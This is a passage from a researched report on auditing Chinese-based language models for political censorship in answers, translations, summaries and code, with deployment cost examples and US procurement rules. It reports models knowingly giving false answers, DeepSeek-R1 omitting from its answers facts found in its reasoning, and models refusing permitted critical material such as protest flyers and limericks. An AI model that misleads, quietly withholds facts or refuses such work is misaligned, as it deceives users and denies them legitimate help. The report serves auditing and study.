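| Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 (built on Qwen) | 16 points |
| Cloudflare's clef-flash (built on Qwen) | 15.8 points |
| Google's Gemini Decision 1 | 5.1 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions | −0.2 points |

This is some of the best evidence that a political gap can carry over into a non-chat task. Three companies trained their models separately, and the models showed a similar gap, so their shared starting point is the most likely cause. A stricter test would train a Qwen model and a non-Qwen model on the same company's data and compare the gaps. Hirundo also sells the remedy, so an independent test would be valuable.

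None of these comparisons shows whether a developer intended the censorship. A developer could add 30 censored examples on purpose or pick them up by accident when training on another model's output. Similarly, a gap in the base model may exist because the developer removed critical articles from the training text or because it collected whatever Chinese censors had left online.

### Missing and withheld knowledge

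A model that leaves out a fact may never have learned it. This explanation is weaker for a translation or summary, because the source text contains the fact.

One correct answer is often enough to show that a model has the knowledge, because it's unlikely to guess a specific name or date by chance. But the auditor may have to ask many times. If a model mentions a fact in 5% of its answers, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including it at least once, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. The auditor can also ask in another language or have the model sort true statements from false ones, though the sorting score has to be clearly above chance.

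*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses this kind of inconsistency to test ways of making models more honest. The tests used 90 questions, on subjects such as Falun Gong and Xinjiang, that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly. Most of the methods helped, including further training on general examples of honest behavior, and the most effective also worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. When Qwen judged its own answers, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

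In these cases, the model had learned the facts but usually left them out of its answers. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers picked questions that the model could sometimes answer. They also took their list of true facts from another language model's answers, which may contain mistakes.

### Comparing reasoning with answers

Reasoning models provide another way to look for withheld knowledge, because a fact can appear in the written reasoning but not in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from articles censored in China. They used DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025.

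Only 12 topics led to hard blocks. The API rejected four prompts with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for the other eight. In 72 other cases, the reasoning contained key words from the prompt but the answer contained none of them. An auditor who counted only errors and empty answers would have found 12 of these 84 cases.

The 72 cases are less certain than the 12, because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating the words in its title. The researchers also had only 20 control topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, and none produced such an answer. If the true rate for controls were also 11%, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 20. Other comparisons of key words showed a statistically significant difference between sensitive and control topics. However, the controls weren't about China, and harmless Chinese topics would have been better.

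Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and had it write an answer. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" appeared in many of V3's answers but not in R1's. The absence of "transparency" may mean that R1 left relevant content out of its answers, but a word like "objective" could easily come from a planning note in R1's reasoning to be objective. V3 might copy that word into its answer, while R1's answer would not need it.

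The study can't separate the effects of the filter from those of the weights, because all the answers came through DeepSeek's API. Running the same prompts on the downloaded model would show how much censorship remains without the filter. *R1dacted* found almost no censorship in the distilled models, although Qiu and colleagues write that it found more there than they found in R1.

### State media in the training text

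The best evidence on training text comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature*. The researchers searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long passages that also appeared in about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts or about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

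More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's wording.

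Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words, and counted how often the models completed the phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. An auditor can run this test on any downloaded model. It can show that the text was probably in the training data, but not that the text changed the model's behavior.

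To test the effect directly, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 13B extra training on one of three sets of Chinese documents, followed by standard post-training in English. They then asked it 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
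| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news without a script | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. All three training sets made its answers more favorable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news from the same dates on the same topics.

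Unlike most research in this area, this study is an experiment. No one trained the model to refuse or gave it political instructions, yet its answers moved toward the government's position. It is less clear how well the experiment represents commercial training. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have changed it more than they would change a model trained on billions of Chinese pages. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but acknowledge they don't know how closely either experiment resembles what companies do.

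Other states' media may have similar effects. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked four American models almost 5,000 political questions about these countries, both in each country's own language and in English. The less media freedom a country had, the more favorable to its government the answers in its own language were compared with those in English. The pattern was the same when they used Chinese or Spanish instead of English. This is a correlation, and countries with little media freedom may also differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing exists online in their language.

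### What differences between languages show

If training text causes the gap, models from many developers should behave differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

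Ahmed and colleagues compared answers to prompts written in simplified and traditional Chinese characters, which keeps the wording of the prompts almost identical. For example, ChatGPT's simplified-character answer about the Uyghurs mentioned only "tense relations" with the Han majority, while its traditional-character answer described camps and genocide.

They also trained a detector to tell censored from uncensored Chinese text, using Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship rules. On news articles it had never seen, it was 91% accurate, correctly labeling 93% of those from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the New York Times. The two outlets also differ in style, which may explain some of that accuracy. Control prompts about ordinary nouns help check for this, since a difference in style should show up in those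 answers too.

With Chinese prompts, the detector found significantly more censored-looking answers in simplified characters for four of the seven American models: GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2. Both Claude models and GPT-4o Mini showed no such difference. Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence of bias in all seven models, but they ran eight tests on each, using four measures with both Chinese and English prompts. If the tests were independent, an unbiased model would have about a 34% chance of failing at least one. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o, the only model that failed all four tests with Chinese prompts.

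A model whose answers differ little between languages may still favor China in both. *Model Audit*, an update on the website of Waight and colleagues' project, covers nine newer models, all of which still favored China more in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favorable one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favorable to China. It was the most pro-China model in both languages. The update excludes questions that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

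An auditor can therefore infer a likely cause from which languages and models show the difference. A modest tilt that appears in one language across many developers' models probably comes from the training text, whereas post-training is the likelier cause when one developer's model censors in every language. For example, when Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 81% of them in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Training data probably doesn't explain the Farsi result, because Chinese state media is unlikely to make up much of the Farsi text on the internet.

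### What edited models show

Several companies have edited Chinese models to remove their political censorship, and the published results look impressive. If a model answers normally after an edit, the censorship was in the weights, and the model could at least learn to answer.

| Original model | Edited by | Test | Censored before | Censored after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
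| Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo | 500 questions written by Hirundo | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity | 10,030 prompts that R1 censored | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows are the editing companies' own figures, as reported in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Interpretic's 3.5% is 4 answers out of 113, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. Hirundo's measure includes bias and propaganda as well as censorship, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

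The third row concerns R1 1776, which Perplexity released in 2025. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues tested it through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers. But this result may not hold for other versions, since Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Perplexity's smaller, 70-billion-parameter model still refused some topics.

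An uncensored answer can also be wrong. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the prompts with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two judge models rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method, so they had some interest in the outcome. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer from its edited Qwen model isn't necessarily correct.

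Removing refusals may also leave the state's version of events in place. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Hirundo found censorship or political bias in nearly nine in ten of one Qwen model's answers on sensitive subjects. It also reports that removing a Qwen model's safety training exposes political bias instead of making the model neutral. This fits the shift from refusal to reframing in Qwen's newer models. If a model has learned both to refuse and to repeat official claims, stopping the refusals could make it repeat those claims more often.

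Edited models give limited evidence of what caused a habit, because further training can override it whether it came from post-training or from the pretraining data. Further training can also add facts, so a correct answer from R1 after Perplexity trained it on 40,000 prompts doesn't prove that R1 knew the fact before. A correct answer after an edit that adds no facts would be better evidence of withheld knowledge. Interpretic calls its method a "targeted weight edit" but hasn't published a paper or code that would let others check that description.

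### Why a fix for questions may not reach translations

Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored its answers to nearly every direct question about sensitive subjects, but they saw no evidence of censorship when it translated or summarized texts. They tested both tasks on the 1,965 deleted articles, which GPT-4o had first translated into English, and on 55 Wikipedia pages about sensitive subjects.

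The result makes it unlikely that R1 often refuses such tasks or replaces the text with a political statement, but the paper doesn't describe any check for missing or softened facts. R1 could have translated every article and still changed "soldiers shot protesters" to "an incident occurred".

A model's answers to questions are a poor guide to whether an edit has removed censorship in other tasks. If direct questions trigger the censorship, an edit may remove only the response to that trigger. The model could still use official wording in translations, because the edit did not change that behavior and the test did not check for it.

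Limited evidence suggests that edits work less completely on other tasks. Hirundo's edit of Qwen3-Coder cut the share of censored answers by 91%. Leybovich reports that when the company applied a similar edit to 17 decision models, the gap between requests about China and requests about other places shrank by only 46% to 82%. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ. Luria concludes from a retest of Qwen3-Coder's programs that the edit closed all three security gaps, but the retest was mostly too small to show that.

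To test whether an edit has changed translations or summaries, an auditor should run the original and edited models on the same matched passages and subtract one model's difference in differences from the other's. Suppose an edit cuts censored chatbot answers from 87% to 4% but only narrows the gap in coverage between summaries of Chinese and Brazilian protests from 30 points to 27. The summaries are then almost as selective as before. The auditor should also check the harmless passages separately, because an edit that makes every summary longer would raise coverage without making the model less selective about China.

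## What a result means for people who deploy the model

An audit might find that a downloaded model loses important facts more often when it translates texts about China. How much this matters depends on who uses the model and for what. A company that uses it to answer questions about hotel bookings may never run into the problem, but an asylum office could reject an applicant because a translation left out an important fact.

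### How widely people use these models

Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from its site over the previous year, more than any other country's. Most of those downloads were of Qwen models. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, the site counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprinted China Daily article. Moonshot gets attention far out of proportion to its downloads. Qwen had about 55 times as many, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026).

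Alibaba gives a higher figure of more than 3 billion downloads, but news outlets disagree about the period it covers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes it as six months of downloads, while China Daily and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) describe it as a running total across all platforms.

The 3 billion figure fits the other numbers better as a running total than as a six-month count. Qwen had already reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, according to EHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Adding the 2,045 million from 2026 gives about 2.75 billion, and other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, could easily account for the remaining 250 million. If 3 billion were a six-month count, those sites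 would have to account for about a billion downloads in half a year. Most of the gap between 3 billion and 2,045 million is explained if the first number is a running total and the second covers only 2026, though TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* treats the gap as a sign that Alibaba exaggerated.

Neither number measures how many people use Qwen. A company with 100 servers that each fetch a fresh copy of a model every night makes 36,500 downloads a year, while another company can download a model once and serve millions of customers. The most downloaded models are also small and often old. According to theCUBE Research, a years-old model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It produces embeddings for search and writes no text, so it can't soften a translation. Among models that list their size, those with under a billion parameters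 account for 83% of all-time downloads.

The amount of text that models process is a better measure of use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handled 69 trillion tokens in one week of August 2026, and Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of them, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. But this figure covers only OpenRouter's customers, who may choose cheap models more often than other companies do. It also leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own computers.

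### How a model reaches people who never chose it

The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) gives the best account of hidden use. The US House Select Committee on China wrote it with the House Committee on Homeland Security. The committees examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff.

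Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Few of those guests can know that a Chinese model summarized their complaint. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional committees that they had paid no Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common such use is.

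Cursor is a clearer case of concealment. Its maker, Anysphere, built the Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public found out only because an independent developer identified the base model.

Models spread further through altered copies. Hugging Face counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, and Constellation Research quotes its estimate that 180 to 210 more appear each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes other sites. Many of these copies are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). An audit of Alibaba's official file may therefore not apply to the file people run, as Perplexity's 8-bit copy showed.

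An American label doesn't guarantee that a model has no Chinese origins. The AI Wire reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first part of 2026 were derived from Chinese models. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, many are Chinese models that have been fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to a company's chips. The exceptions include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

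The chairmen of the two committees want sellers to provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This would help because a buyer who doesn't know the base model doesn't know which censorship to test for. Until sellers provide one, buyers can ask for the contract to name the base model and run matched test items through the finished product. Testing is worthwhile even with an honest seller, since fine-tuning may have weakened the base model's censorship or left it intact.

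The committees also found that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the evidence includes research on models writing less secure code in response to politically sensitive prompts, which is weaker than the committees' warning suggests. But the committees are right that ordinary evaluations can miss such differences. Naseh and colleagues' small model learned to censor Taiwan from 30 censored answers, and its benchmark scores barely changed.

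### Turning an audit into a decision

A deployer can estimate what the censorship will cost with one multiplication:

expected cost per year = items per year × share that is sensitive × extra error rate × cost of an error

The extra error rate is the audit's difference in differences, measured as the share of items with a serious error. The auditor has to count serious errors separately because a 12-point drop in average coverage does not mean a 12% chance of losing an important fact.

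Suppose a travel company uses the model to answer 50,000 customers a day, and an asylum office uses it to translate 40 documents a day for 250 working days. Some of those documents are statements by people who say that China persecuted them.

| | Customer-service tool | Asylum office |
|---|---|---|
| Items per year | 18,250,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that is sensitive | 1 in 100,000 | 15% |
| Extra error rate | 30 points | 12 points |
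| Extra errors per year | 55 | 180 |
| Average cost of an error | $20 | $1,680 |
| Expected cost per year | $1,100 | $302,400 |

The asylum office's cost per error assumes that caseworkers catch nine in ten errors at an interview, at $200 each, and that the tenth leads to a wrong decision and a $15,000 appeal. At that rate, the office would make 18 wrong decisions a year. Those decisions matter more than the money, because the government may deport some applicants before they get an appeal.

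The travel company doesn't need a precise audit. Even if the model failed on every sensitive item, the failures would cost only $3,650 a year, less than a careful audit with bilingual readers would probably cost. The asylum office doesn't need much precision either. If its audit put the extra error rate between 2 and 22 points, the office could expect 3 to 33 wrong decisions a year, and even 3 would justify a change.

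The share of sensitive items is the easiest number to get wrong, because it depends on what the model treats as sensitive, not on what the company considers political. Suppose one in 500 of the travel company's customers mentions Taiwan, and in 5% of those cases the model adds the kind of official wording that Ozerov found. That is 1,825 errors a year. At $20 each, they cost $36,500, over 30 times the first estimate.

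Reading a sample of real requests is a good check, but a small sample can't show that a problem is rare. If nobody finds a sensitive item among 3,000 random requests, the true share could still be as high as about 0.1% (three divided by the sample size, a standard rule for 95% confidence). For the travel company, that would be 18,250 requests a year. Searching all the company's requests for the names and places on the audit's topic list takes less work than reading a large enough sample.

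A newsroom would use the same formula, with corrections and lost trust as the harm. If it translates 20 reports a day and 30% are sensitive, an extra error rate of 12 percentage points on those reports means about five more a week lose an important fact. These errors would mostly favor the same government, so unlike ordinary mistakes, they wouldn't cancel out over a year of coverage.

For code, the client's identity may matter more than the topic. If a Hong Kong democracy group names itself in its system prompt, every request becomes sensitive. The evidence that a model would write weaker code for such a group is thin, but the group has little reason to take the risk.

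### What each safeguard costs and misses

The next table applies six responses to the asylum office. It assumes that a translation is 2,000 tokens long and that a bilingual reader paid $60 an hour takes half an hour to check it. The fees are based on $50 per million output tokens, the mid-2026 price of Anthropic's most expensive model according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. They exclude the charge for input tokens.

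| Response | Cost per year | Extra errors left, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Use another model for everything | $1,000 | Unknown until the office tests that model |
| Send sensitive files to another model, using software that finds 90% of them | $135 plus the software | 18, plus any that the other model makes |
| Compare each translation with a second model's, and have readers check the differences | $19,500 | 54 |
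| Have readers check every sensitive file | $45,000 | 9, if they catch 95% |
| Edit the weights | Little, if a public edit exists | 32 to 97 |
| Retest after each update | Some computing and a few days of reading | 180, until the office acts on the result |

The asylum office translates so little that switching to another model would be cheap. The travel company has 18 million conversations a year. At perhaps 1,000 tokens each, it would pay about $91,000 a year even for Anthropic's much cheaper Haiku 4.5, at $5 per million tokens. It would save what it now spends on running Qwen, but avoiding errors with an expected cost of $1,100 is a poor reason to switch.

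The asylum office should compare how often each model fails on sensitive documents, not only the difference in differences. Losing a fact from a statement harms the applicant equally whether the cause is censorship or the model's poor Uyghur. The office may be unable to send confidential statements to an outside company, and would then need another open-weight model with a different origin. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. That model may still be good enough, since a general ranking is weak evidence of how well a model translates testimony.

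Routing by topic depends on recognizing the topic. Keyword lists miss euphemisms, and a Chinese model that does the sorting may have the same blind spots as the model it is meant to guard against. The asylum office could avoid both problems by routing every file from a Chinese applicant, but it would then miss a Kazakh citizen who describes a detention camp in Xinjiang. Many companies already route requests by price. 龙's article describes a UBS report in which companies save expensive models for hard reasoning and send simple tasks to cheap ones, including Chinese open models. Translating a witness statement looks like a simple task, so routing by price could send it to the kind of model the office is trying to avoid.

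Comparing two translations catches an omission only if the second model doesn't make it too, so two models built on Qwen would be a bad pair. The figure in the table assumes the comparison finds 70% of the 180 errors and also flags 5% of the other documents, which leaves readers with about 617 documents to check instead of 10,000. Most of those will be false alarms, and readers who keep finding nothing wrong tend to become careless.

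Human review is the best of these safeguards for documents that decide a case, if the reviewer compares the translation with the original. The main obstacle may be finding reviewers, since an office that uses a model because it has no Uyghur translators can't simply hire some to check the model's work.

Editing the weights looks cheap. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report puts the cost at $4,400 for cutting one Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. But those refusals were safeguards against misuse, and removing refusals doesn't remove softened wording. The range in the table assumes that an edit works as well on translations as Hirundo's did on decision models, where it closed 46% to 82% of the gap, but nobody has shown that it would.

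Retesting is necessary because a new version can replace refusals with reframing, as Qwen's did, though retesting alone doesn't prevent errors. If the office runs downloaded weights, it only has to repeat the test when it updates the model or the software around it, but a hosted service can change at any time. Larger companies have more to test. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing costs. It makes sense to start with the models that write text people rely on.

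The asylum office would probably do best to use a different model for all files and have a person read the passages that decide a case. The travel company can keep its model and add a simple rule for place names.

### The argument over dependence

The House chairmen worry more about influence than about single errors. In the foreword to the report, they write that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption embeds the Communist Party's ideology in foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing.

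The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer later changes the terms, so users depend on the developer mainly for future versions. That could still become a problem, since Alibaba has said it wants to charge its heaviest users and China's government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

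By contrast, Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* describes open models as cheaper and easier to control, because users can adapt them and run them on their own computers. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds privacy and the ability to audit the model to these advantages. The House committees agree that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and they concede that American developers have no open model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Chinese state media call the warnings protectionist. The charge has some basis, since the first group of recommendations in the committees' report is titled "Build the American Alternative", but a commercial motive doesn't make a test result wrong.

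Much of the disagreement depends on whether people count one company's errors or the total across companies. A travel company can reasonably ignore 55 errors a year. If 10,000 companies do the same, they produce 550,000 errors, most of them leaning toward one government's view, and no company has a financial reason to prevent its share. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies makes a similar point about security in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), saying that companies will ignore it to save money at the start. The concern about the total number of errors is reasonable, but we don't know how much harm they do, because counting them doesn't show whether they change anyone's opinions.

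The popularity of Chinese models does not show that their censorship is harmless. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that observers expected censorship to hold these models back, but DeepSeek and others competed worldwide anyway. Many buyers may never use the models on censored subjects, and others may not notice what is missing.

Evidence from other countries is thin. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. Those customers get the low price but not necessarily the control that comes with running a model themselves. In Taiwan, Qwen3Guard's false alarms about harmless political prompts would be a direct problem for anyone who used it to moderate a discussion site. In the South Korean case in the House report, which concerns a different risk, someone broke into banks with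 a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

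## Judging a claim that a model is neutral

After an audit, a developer or buyer may want to call a model neutral. The word can mean at least four things, and a model can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

| Meaning | What it requires | How a model can meet it and fail another |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The model handles matched inputs alike | It changes "soldiers shot protesters" to "an incident occurred" for every country, so every translation is unfaithful |
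| Fidelity | The output keeps what the supplied text states | It translates a government's false denial exactly, so the output is inaccurate |
| Accuracy | Its factual statements are true | It gives only true facts, all of them flattering to one side |
| Balance | It presents competing opinions fairly | It gives a false denial as much space as the evidence against it |

The equal-treatment row also shows a limit of the difference in differences. A model that softens its description of every killing has a difference of zero, so an auditor should publish the raw omission rates too.

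### What an auditor can test without taking sides

An auditor can compare a translation or summary with its source and test a program's security by attacking it. Neither test requires deciding which political view is right, so fidelity and equal treatment are the best standards for these tasks.

A model that has to choose between place names such as "Tibet" and "Xizang" has no neutral option. The auditor can only check whether the model follows the convention the user requested, and whether it handles disputes elsewhere, such as the Falklands or Malvinas, in the same way. Programs can have the same problem. The international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, so a model that copies the standard into a drop-down menu also reproduces a political position.

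Summaries depend on a judgment about what matters. In the earlier invented example about a chemical plant, the summaries covered 33% of the weighted facts for China and 76% for Brazil. Suppose another reader cares more about the economy and gives the jobs and the plant's safety a weight of 3 and the tear gas and detentions a weight of 1. Coverage becomes 50% for China and 65% for Brazil. The gap shrinks from 43 points to 15, but coverage is still lower for China. It makes sense to have people with different politics set the weights separately, and to trust a result only if it holds under every set of weights.

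Choosing the controls also takes judgment. Frank paired Tiananmen with Kent State, where soldiers killed four students. Someone could reasonably object that the two events differ too much in scale for equal treatment to mean anything. Swapping only the place names in an otherwise identical text largely avoids this objection.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published several tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

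The test consisted of 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. "Four times as many" therefore overstates this model's English rate, which was only about double the American one. CAISI ran the weights itself, so a service filter can't explain the gap.

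In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. It reported a "CCP alignment score", which is the average share of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with in an answer. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had changed the questions, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. For example, Kimi's 26% doesn't mean that it is twice as censored as DeepSeek V3.1.

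Three of CAISI's assessments from 2026 report no censorship results, so a buyer can't take them as evidence that the models are neutral. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for ability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

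CAISI's score measures accuracy, so someone first has to decide which narratives are misleading. It also covers only question answering. CAISI tests how well models program, but not whether their code gets worse for certain clients. It could test this with PortBench, its private benchmark in which models rewrite software in another programming language, by running the same tasks with different clients named in the prompt.

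European tests have a similar gap. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's "information guidance". StopFake describes an audit by Policy Genome that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers supported the Kremlin's claims. The audit is useful evidence that the language of a question matters, but it used very few questions and tested only chat, not translation, summarization or coding.

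### What federal buyers must ask for

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, turned it into purchasing rules that December. Contracts for language models must now address two principles:

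- Truth-seeking: a model must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking is close to accuracy, and ideological neutrality is closer to balance. But neutrality depends partly on the developer's intent, so judging a model by this standard could miss a slant that the model absorbed by accident, like the one Waight and colleagues produced by training on state media.

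The memo sets no standard test or pass mark. At a minimum, sellers have to provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask for bias test results, such as those from matched pairs of political prompts. It can ask whether any training was done abroad and whether the model was changed to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal government. That last question is the most relevant to a Chinese model, because its developer may have tuned it to uphold "core socialist values", but agencies don't have to ask it.

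The rules apply however an agency uses the model, so they cover non-chat tasks, but OMB says almost nothing about those tasks. One footnote mentions a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. The memo doesn't mention translation or programming. A model could meet every documented requirement and still leave the soldiers out of a translated news report.

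The requirements leave a larger gap for open-weight models. They don't apply to models that an agency gets under a free, open-source license, although the agency should still check those models before use. An office that downloads Qwen to translate documents may therefore never sign a contract that the rules cover. The requirements also exempt national security systems, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

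Later guidance hasn't closed these gaps. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its own buyers in May. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July about "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". But a request to translate a page isn't a factual question. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration may offer a way to close the gaps. NIST describes the agreement as support for testing AI at the purchasing stage, and those tests could include translations and summaries.

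### The same standard for American models

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of American models. It was published by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech. In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from six companies on five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, they named four targets, such as the president or the government, and ran seven prompts five times each, which produced 13,524 usable responses.

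Two of the prompts asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the freer places and 34% for the restrictive ones. When the prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the refusal rate was 41% for both groups, so a test that only counted refusals to give an opinion would have missed this difference. When the models did answer the opinion questions, they were more likely to say that users should support the freer governments, and less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of the difference in support.

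The next table shows refusals of critical material. Each percentage comes from up to 200 responses.

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (China) | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (US) | 0% | 0% |
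| Grok 4 Fast (US) | 0% | 0% |

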